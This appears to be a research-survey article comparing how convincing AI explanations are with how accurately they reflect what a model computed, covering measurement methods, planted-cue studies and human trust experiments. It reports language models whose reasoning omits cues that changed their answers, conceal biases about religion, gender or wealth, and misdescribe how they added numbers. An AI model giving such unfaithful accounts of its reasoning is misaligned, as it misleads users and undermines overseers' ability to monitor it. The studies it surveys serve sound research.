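# Plausible and Faithful AI Explanations: Why Human Ratings Do Not Show What a Model Computed

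## What plausibility and faithfulness mean and how each is measured

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why a network refused a loan or flagged a scan. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build tools that give reasons for a network's outputs, and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now explain their own answers in fluent prose. Such an explanation can be good in two different senses: people may find it convincing, or it may correctly report what produced the output.

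Later papers often cite the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already separated "descriptive" explanations from "persuasive" ones, and worried that if researchers judge and tune explanations by what users prefer, the users' cognitive biases will end up in the explanations. Herman later withdrew the paper, unhappy with the writing.

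Jacovi and Goldberg were concerned that people would confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation beside it for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that when there are legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

### One loan refusal, four explanations

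Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. With the same finances and a different postcode, she would have got the money. She also has fairly high debts, which the model barely weighed. Here are four things the bank could write to her:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "Your postcode counted heavily against you. Past borrowers there often failed to repay." | "Your debts are too high for your income." |
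| **Implausible** | "We would have approved the same application from the other side of your street." | "You applied on a Tuesday." |

The sentence about the other side of the street sounds absurd, but it accurately describes a model whose decision changes abruptly at a postcode boundary. The sentence about debts is more troublesome because the applicant has no reason to doubt it. A loan officer might well have said the same thing, and her debts really are high. She could spend a year paying them down and then be refused again.

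US law requires lenders who refuse credit to send a notice with the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read this as a legal requirement for faithfulness. They point out that without it, a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race.

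An explanation's plausibility depends on its reader, whereas its faithfulness depends on the model it explains. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by keeping an explanation fixed and changing the system. Suppose the bank installs a new model that does weigh debts heavily. The same letter about debts is now faithful, but the applicant finds it exactly as convincing as before. The finding that the two properties vary independently is called *dissociation*, and it means that neither can be inferred from the other. The example shows that dissociation is possible, but experiments are needed to establish how far it holds for real systems and readers.

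### Correct answers, true statements and faithful explanations

The letter about debts contains no false statement about the applicant, and the refusal may have been the right decision if she would have defaulted. The letter can still misreport why the model refused.

An explanation can also be faithful but wrong about the facts. Suppose the model reads an income of 30,000 as 3,000 and refuses the applicant for that reason. The explanation "Your income of 3,000 is too low" is false about the applicant and supports a wrong answer, but it is faithful. It is also what an engineer would want to see. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, which can get an answer wrong and still faithfully report the reasoning that led to it.

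Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that researchers who test faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because those bring in people's ideas of what the model *should* have done. Research practice is less clear-cut than this rule. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reviews the procedures in 18 papers and warns that the accuracy of an answer, the validity of the reasoning and the model's response to an intervention are different measurements.

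### The kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* scores parts of the input, such as words or image regions, by their importance to the output, and is usually shown as a heat map. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after the answer, by the same model or another tool. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Such a generator learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in the set-up ensures that its text matches what the model did. A *self-explanation* is a language model's explanation of its own answer.

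*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) shows how a model can generate several explanations for one prediction. In its example, a model predicts that a customer will buy a product, based on the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful". When prompted for steps, the model generates the explanation that two positive terms outweigh one negative term. When prompted for important words, it lists "expensive", "high quality" and "very useful". When prompted for a counterfactual, it generates the explanation that it would have predicted no purchase if the review had called the product expensive and not very useful. All three explanations sound plausible, but only the counterfactual has an obvious check, which is to run the model on the altered review and see whether it predicts no purchase.

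A *reasoning trace*, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Traces are a special case of explanation because they may help produce the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are part of the computation from traces that mainly rationalise. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and as unfaithful when the prompt also influences the answer by a shortcut that bypasses the trace. A trace can agree with the answer even when the model takes this shortcut.

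Users of the leading commercial products mostly do not see raw reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the visible text is always a summary written by a different model, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. A summary may misrepresent the trace, which may itself misrepresent what produced the answer, so results about raw traces do not necessarily apply to what customers read.

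### How researchers measure plausibility

The direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people to rate an explanation, say from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, or to rank several explanations of the same output.

The indirect method compares the explanation with a *human rationale*, meaning the words or image regions that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the machine's highlighted words that people also marked) with recall (the share of people's words that the machine found):

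F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" is labeled "negative". If annotators mark only "boring" and the machine highlights "boring" and "ok", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. These scores can be calculated from the two sets of highlights without running the model again, which suggests that they don't measure faithfulness.

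Overlap may not be a very good measure of plausibility either. Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the output of ten systems from the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system must answer a question and select the sentences that support its answer. Overlap-type scores correlated poorly with the human quality ratings. So two papers that report "plausibility" may not have measured the same thing if one used ratings and the other used overlap.

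Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a rating means little unless we know who gave it, because a patient may be impressed by technical vocabulary that a doctor would recognise as wrong. They add that on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, sensible annotators give different reasons for the same label, or choose different labels, so scoring against a single reference rationale penalises explanations that many people would accept.

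### How researchers measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead work out what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour, change something, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

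Shanklin and colleagues give formulas for two standard measures of explanations that highlight parts of the input. Let *s(x)* be the model's score for its own answer on input *x*, and let *R* be the highlighted parts.

- Comprehensiveness = *s(x)* − *s(x without R)*. If the answer really depended on *R*, then removing *R* should hurt, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency = *s(x)* − *s(R alone)*. If *R* was enough to support the answer, then the score should survive on *R* alone, so lower is better.

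In the loan example, using made-up numbers, the model's score for "refuse" is 0.90. Replacing the applicant's debts with those of a typical approved customer lowers the score to 0.88, so the explanation about debts has a comprehensiveness of 0.02. Replacing her postcode instead lowers the score to 0.35, for a comprehensiveness of 0.55. Keeping her postcode and making everything else typical gives a score of 0.84, for a sufficiency of 0.06. The postcode explanation does well on both measures.

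A full feature attribution gives a number for every part of the input, so it supports a more demanding test. *Infidelity* compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that actually happens, over many random changes to the input:

Infidelity = average of (*φ · I* − [*s(x)* − *s(x − I)*])²

Here *I* is the change, *φ* is the list of importance scores, and *φ · I* is the drop in score that the attribution predicts. A value of zero would mean that every prediction was exactly right.

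Free-text explanations need other tests. One adds a *cue* to the input, such as a hint at a particular answer, and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. The *acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that do. This test can show that an explanation left out a real cause, but it can't show that an explanation is fully faithful, because one that mentions the cue may still be wrong about everything else.

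Researchers can also test a reasoning trace by altering it. Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways to do this, both taken from Lanham and colleagues. Researchers can cut the trace off partway and ask the model for its answer, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that most such tests assess a whole response. A trace could easily pass such a test even if half of its steps had no effect on the answer.

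These interventions also have problems. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a missing comma can change its prediction. It may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks strange. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for self-explanations. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because repeated runs and a comparison with irrelevant edits can account for much of the noise. But these problems are a reason to distrust a result based on one run and one deletion. Faithfulness measures can also rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the order another gives two explanations. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How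 You Measure* (2026) reports that scoring the same traces in a different way moved one model from first place to seventh.

### Simulatability

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In the basic version, a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's answer without access to the model. A stricter variant, simulation precision, counts only cases where the explanation leads the reader to a definite guess. Simulatability falls between plausibility and faithfulness because it needs a reader, as plausibility does, but checks the reader's guesses against the model's actual behaviour.

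A reader may guess correctly without the explanation, so careful studies report the gain over guesses made without one. Researchers now often use language models as the readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations raised the accuracy of predictor models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. This is evidence that self-explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, but with gains of this size, many of them could still be unfaithful.

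Predicting a model is different from doing a task well with its help. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps would show how the model reached its answer.

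### Three claims and what would test them

The argument that plausible explanations are a poor guide to what a model computed is really three arguments, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **A plausible explanation can be unfaithful.** One clear case is enough to establish this, for instance a convincing explanation that omits a cue which demonstrably changed the answer. To refute it, someone would need a method that guarantees faithfulness whenever people are convinced. Jacovi and Goldberg think counterexamples are close to inevitable, because any explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong on some inputs. The more useful question is how often it happens.

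2. **People's ratings do not track faithfulness.** This concerns a whole set of explanations, and it does not follow from claim 1, since a thermometer that is sometimes wrong can still track temperature. To test it, researchers need ratings and faithfulness scores for the same explanations. A correlation near zero would support the claim, as would ratings that hold steady when someone replaces faithful explanations with invented ones. A solid positive correlation, across several faithfulness measures, would count against it.

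3. **Optimising for people's approval lowers faithfulness.** This is a claim about cause and effect. Agarwal and colleagues put it cautiously: the push for plausibility "may come at the cost of" faithfulness. Claim 2 does not imply it. If ratings had no connection at all with faithfulness, then picking the best-rated explanations would, on average, leave faithfulness where it was. A fall requires something more, for example training that rewards a model for leaving out reasons people dislike. The cleanest test takes two copies of one model, trains only one of them towards responses that people prefer (*preference optimisation*), and measures the faithfulness of both. If the trained copy scores lower, that supports the claim; if it scores the same or higher, that counts against it. The comparison gets harder to read if the training also changes the answers, because the two copies are then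 explaining different things.

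## Tests on models of how often a fluent explanation is unfaithful

Researchers can show that a fluent explanation is unfaithful without asking anyone to rate it. They check whether the explanation mentions something they know affected the model's answer. The simplest way to know of such an influence is to plant it.

### The planted-cue test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
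2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the option that the cue favoured.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the cue.

Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Verbal cues changed the model's answer to the cued option in 10,276 cases, and the model acknowledged the cue in its reasoning trace in 7,161 of them (69.7%). In the other 3,115 cases, the model gave other reasons for its answer, although it had picked a different option without the cue.

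It matters that the cue pointed to a wrong option, because a model given a correct cue might have solved the problem by itself on the second attempt. A trace that omitted the cue could then still be faithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two cues they used. One was a set of worked examples in which the right option was always (A), and the other was a remark from the user, who thought the answer was A but was curious to hear the model's view. One of the questions was whether it is plausible that LeBron James, a basketball player, took a corner kick. The models' answers often shifted towards the one the cue suggested, and their explanations typically didn't mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues measured the effect as a drop in accuracy,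 whereas later studies count how often explanations acknowledge the cue.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, measured how often two models that write long reasoning traces before answering acknowledged the cues that had changed their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length did not show that it was complete.

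### Where the figures stand in 2026

Outside researchers usually get only summaries of the traces of the leading commercial models, so the larger tests of 2026 use open-weight ones. Across Young's 12 models, acknowledgment rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The type of cue made a large difference:

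| Cue | What it tells the model | Answers changed | Cue acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Professor | An expert believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Leaked key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

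The acknowledgment rate for the consistency cue is probably too low. Young ran each question once per condition, and any edit to a prompt can change an answer by chance. A sixth cue, which moved the favoured option to position A and added no text, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens: 186 answers changed in 5,976 attempts. If all 186 changed by chance, and the 650 consistency cases include a similar number of unacknowledged chance changes, the true acknowledgment rate for the consistency cue would be about 50%. The same correction would barely change the rate for the leaked key.

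DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. The higher score is not good evidence of progress, because Young's cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The measured rate of acknowledgment can depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* rescored the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The methods disagreed most on cases involving the professor's opinion. A lenient method, which accepted nearly any mention of the professor, put acknowledgment at 97.3%. A stricter one, which used another language model to check whether the trace gave his opinion as a *reason* for the answer, put it at 53.9%. In 883 cases, the trace passed the lenient test but failed the strict one. Someone reading those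 traces would at least learn that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, but not that it had determined the answer.

A user who reads only the final answer learns less than one who also reads the reasoning trace. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), keyword searches found the cue in both trace and answer in 32.4% of the cases where the model followed it, only in the trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a cue 819 times and never mentioned it in its answers. The searches may overcount mentions, because the keywords include common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in a long trace by accident. The prompt asked the model to select an option, not to say what had influenced it, so a short answer that omits the cue is incomplete but hardly a false explanation.

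*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a setting closer to ordinary use than exam questions with planted hints. Its cues reveal something about the user, for instance that she is conservative, before the model discusses a county vote on resettling refugees. The cue arrives either in her message or through a tool, as when an AI assistant looks up her email. It is either a plain summary of her views or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers checked whether the answer took her side and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to her. They counted only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

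They combine the two checks into one rate:

Unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

In an invented example where half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those have a trace that records the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. On all 15 open-weight models in the study, unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool. On every model, traces also recorded the decision less often when the preference had to be inferred. This gap remained when the researchers compared summaries and raw material that models had rated as about equally clear, so the difficulty of reading the raw material does not fully explain it.

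Telling models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for cues in the user's message. Most planted-cue tests put the cue in the prompt, so their acknowledgment rates probably overstate how often assistants that gather information on their own would mention a cue.

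### Influences that nobody planted

A model could acknowledge every planted professor and leaked answer key and still omit the applicant's postcode.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore automated the search for candidates. A language model reads a sample of the inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might sway a decision. For each feature, the system writes two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without, and runs the tested model on both. The system reports features that shift decisions in one direction by more than chance would allow and that the tested model's reasoning cites in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

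One result resembles the bank's misleading letter about debts. The researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications and left the finances unchanged. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, both explanations could pass for a loan officer's reasoning, but the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in the refusal and was outweighed by his creditworthiness in the approval.

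In hiring decisions, the search also found unmentioned effects of gender, of names associated with Black Americans and, in one model, of the ability to speak Spanish. These effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, which is small for any one applicant but would add up over thousands of decisions. The search only covers features the proposing model suggests.

These experiments show that the explanations omit real influences. None of them measured how readers respond, so whoever reads the examples has to judge whether people would find the explanations convincing.

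### Comparing every stated reason with every actual one

An explanation can be unfaithful by omitting a factor that influenced the answer or by citing one that made no difference. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) look for both errors by scoring each concept in a question twice.

The first score is the concept's actual effect. A helper model, GPT-4o, edits the question so that one concept changes or disappears and the rest stays the same. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and measure how far the spread of answers moves, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

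Actual effect = average over edits of KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before)

The second score is the implied effect, the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question. It approaches 1 when explanations often cite the concepts that affect the answer and rarely cite the rest, and it falls below 0 when they do the reverse. Because 50 responses give noisy estimates, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts across all the questions.

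An example shows why both scores are needed. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. In both versions, its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

The social-bias test used 30 deliberately ambiguous questions from a set Turpin and colleagues had adapted. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, the low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the question is which man is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations all cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), and none cited their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64).

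That hidden influence made GPT-4o more cautious, so it was not straightforward prejudice. When the question mentioned the men's wealth, GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed that detail, the question was no less ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. The caution may be welcome, but GPT-4o gave the wrong reason for it. Matton and colleagues suspect the caution came from safety training, which teaches models to hold back when a question touches on social identity.

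Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's higher score is weak evidence that it is more faithful, because the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily and its explanations more often masked social bias.

The same three models scored lower on 30 medical exam questions about hypothetical patients, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. One patient was a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment more than any other concept in the case (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

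The scores are rough estimates because each test has 30 questions and the helper model sometimes makes mistakes in its edits. All six are above zero, though, so the explanations carried some information about what mattered. This agrees with the evidence that self-explanations help readers predict a model's behaviour.

### A misreported method

All the tests so far change an input and observe the output. They can reveal that an explanation names the wrong influences, but they can't easily detect one that names the right influences and describes the wrong procedure.

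Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a fluent but unfaithful explanation. The researchers traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum roughly and one that computed its last digit exactly, which together produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

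No planted cue could have exposed this, because the method the model describes and the one it uses depend on the same two numbers and give the same total when they work. An observer who sees only questions and answers can hardly tell them apart. Internal evidence also suggests a cause. Anthropic's researchers think the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do addition by itself. If they are right, the explanation would sound familiar to anyone who went to school, and be wrong about the model, because it describes how people are taught to add.

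Internal tracing has also identified faithful reasoning. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it had computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its written reasoning described. But when it gave the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation it claimed to have run. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

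Tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Each case also takes hours of human work, so tracing can show that a particular explanation is unfaithful but cannot yet measure how often this happens.

A cruder experiment suggests that unwritten computation is common. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models with meaningless filler text in place of written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 51.0% to 61.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, though the way the researchers had to run Opus may have skewed the sample. GPT-5.2 gained little on arithmetic and did slightly worse on multiplication. Where accuracy rose, the filler let the model do useful computation that did not appear in the text.

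## Experiments with empty, mismatched or invented explanations

People who read GPT-4o's comments on the bake sale cannot see that the men's wealth shaped the answer, but they might still sense that something is missing. Researchers can test this with experiments in which they control how an explanation relates to the system. They remove the explanation's content, take it from a different system or invent it, and then measure how people respond. In most of these experiments, they randomly assign which version each person sees, so a difference in response can be attributed to the explanation.

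### Empty reasons at a photocopier

Experiments with empty reasons are older than explainable AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people at a university photocopier in New York. An experimenter approached each person just before they started copying and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is almost no explanation, since everyone uses a photocopier to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this a *placebic* reason. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

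| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a small favour if the request includes anything that looks like a reason. They consider the reason itself only when the favour takes some effort.

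These figures are much less certain than the study's fame suggests. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pooled the small and large favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points over no reason, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 11 points. The famous result comes from the small favours alone, where the gain was 33 points with a standard error of 14. The theory also depends on the empty reason helping more with small favours than with large ones, and that difference was 33 points with a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters also knew what the study was meant to show.

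Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran four follow-up studies, three of them at photocopiers. In the first, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" got less agreement than "because I feel really sick", so people were evidently listening to the content. The next two, with 42 and 96 people, were partial replications with different wording and did not reproduce the 1978 result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a far weaker claim than the one most people take from the photocopier experiment, that an empty reason works as well as a real one. The 1978 experiment is relevant here mainly because researchers in explainable AI borrowed its design.

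### Empty explanations from a diet app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. In the scenario, she wants to lose weight and likes salad least of all foods, and the app recommends salad for lunch.

Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, for instance that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten got explanations with some content. They were told that the algorithm would use those details to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake and body mass index, and they also saw how certain the system was about a recommendation.

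Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Eight people in each of the two explanation groups thought the scope and content of the explanations were just right. Eight people in the placebic group also felt they had understood how the app processed the data, as did six in the group with real explanations, which described the processing.

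None of the ten people who got no explanation chose the salad, while four of the ten in each of the other groups did. A difference this large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the explanations changed behaviour. All the participants had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues present the results as descriptive.

The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described nothing. The experiment therefore compares informative text with uninformative text, rather than faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Suppose the bank had written to the loan applicant, "We refused your application because our system assessed it as unsuitable." She would learn nothing from this letter, but it would not lead her to pay down debts that hardly mattered. If she found it satisfying, that would suggest that people reward the form of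 an explanation, but not that they accept wrong reasons as readily as right ones.

Later experiments with placebic explanations have had mixed results. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), one found that they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, another that they raised trust only if people thought a human had given them, and a third that confidence differed significantly between people who received meaningful and meaningless explanations. Whatever the size of the effect, it makes sense to follow Eiband and colleagues' suggestion and compare any new kind of explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Otherwise, the mere presence of an explanation could account for the result.

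Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, followed this advice, but with language models as the readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence rose with an explanation, and Lukassen and colleagues, based on a placebic control, attribute the rise to the presence of text and not to its content. The rise was not uniform. When the readers had to estimate the size of the forecast's error, adding the explanation to the figures it described raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not statistically significant. It is also unclear how closely a language model's confidence resembles a person's.

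Explanations that make little sense to people can reduce their trust in a system, even when it performs well. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations varied in how much sense they made to a human. With the less meaningful explanations, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. An honest explanation that sounds strange, such as the bank's letter about the other side of the street, could lose trust in the same way.

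### A misleading description of a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a case closer to the bank's letter about debts. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of forbidden facts, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court topped the list of desired ones. The researchers deliberately built an objectionable model, which used race and gender and ignored the two facts that the students wanted.

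The model was a readable list of if-then rules, so there was no doubt about what it used. An algorithm generated three other rule lists as explanations of the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and answered the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would trust the model |
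|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too wide to be explained by small group size. The students' reasons fit these figures, since they said they mostly looked for race and gender.

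Lakkaraju and Bastani call the agreement between an explanation's predictions and the model's *fidelity*. The word is confusing here, because the third explanation has 98.2% fidelity and still misreports what the model used. Facts about people are correlated, so a rule about one fact can stand in for a rule about another. The paper's proof uses the extreme case of two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, that always have the same value:

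- The model predicts 1 whenever *x₂* ≥ 0.
- The explanation predicts 1 whenever *x₁* ≥ 0.

The explanation and the model agree on every case that occurs, so fidelity is 100%, although the model never uses *x₁*. To show that the explanation is wrong, someone would have to change *x₂* without changing *x₁*, just as the bank's applicant would have to change her postcode without changing her debts.

The students could not do this because they saw one list of rules and had nothing to check it against. Their error was hardly careless, then, when they treated the explanation as a complete account of what the model used. Most of those who saw an explanation without race and gender trusted the model, even though a notice told them that the explanations were correlational and not causal.

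Another six students could ask the explanation tool questions, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people is a small sample, but it makes sense that asking about race would help, since the explanations misled people by leaving race out.

The algorithm that misled the students used their preferences. It searched for rules that agreed with the model, scored them partly by how many of the facts the students wanted they mentioned, and excluded any that mentioned race or gender. This shows that someone can optimise an explanation for what an audience wants to hear and keep its predictions almost perfectly accurate. It does not show that training for approval would have this effect when nobody intends to mislead.

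### Explanations borrowed from another model

A milder way to mismatch explanations and models is to swap the explanations of two working models. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, did this with 167 people recruited online. Participants estimated the final grades of Portuguese pupils from facts such as their absences and their parents' jobs, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. The size of the revision, called the response shift, was the measure of trust. Someone who starts at 10, sees a prediction of 14 and moves to 13 has a shift of 3.

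The experiment used two AIs, one with a typical error of 2.9 grade points and a less accurate one with an error of 4.1. Participants first practised on 30 pupils with feedback, so they had a chance to learn how good their AI was. Some then saw explanations of their own AI's predictions, which listed the facts that had pushed the predicted grade up or down. Others saw explanations produced for the other AI, and others saw none.

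With the good AI, the study detected no significant difference in shift between people who saw matching explanations and people who saw mismatched ones. People shifted most when they saw no explanation, significantly more than with a matching one. This result points against the claim in Shafti and colleagues' discussion that any explanation earned a "trust bonus" over none, regardless of its quality. With the poor AI, people who saw mismatched explanations shifted less than those who saw matching explanations or none.

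With either AI, people's final estimates were significantly less accurate when the explanations were mismatched than when they matched. Matching explanations may have helped people judge which predictions to follow, which could improve accuracy without changing the average size of the shift.

The two networks learned from the same data and differed only in a training setting, so their explanations may have overlapped a good deal. If so, the "mismatched" explanations were often roughly right, and it is unsurprising that people sometimes treated them like the matched ones. The sample was also small, with 167 participants spread over 12 versions of the experiment, about 14 in each. The significance tests compared averages for each pupil rather than each participant, so they take too little account of chance differences between the groups of participants.

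### Invented reasons for Eurovision predictions

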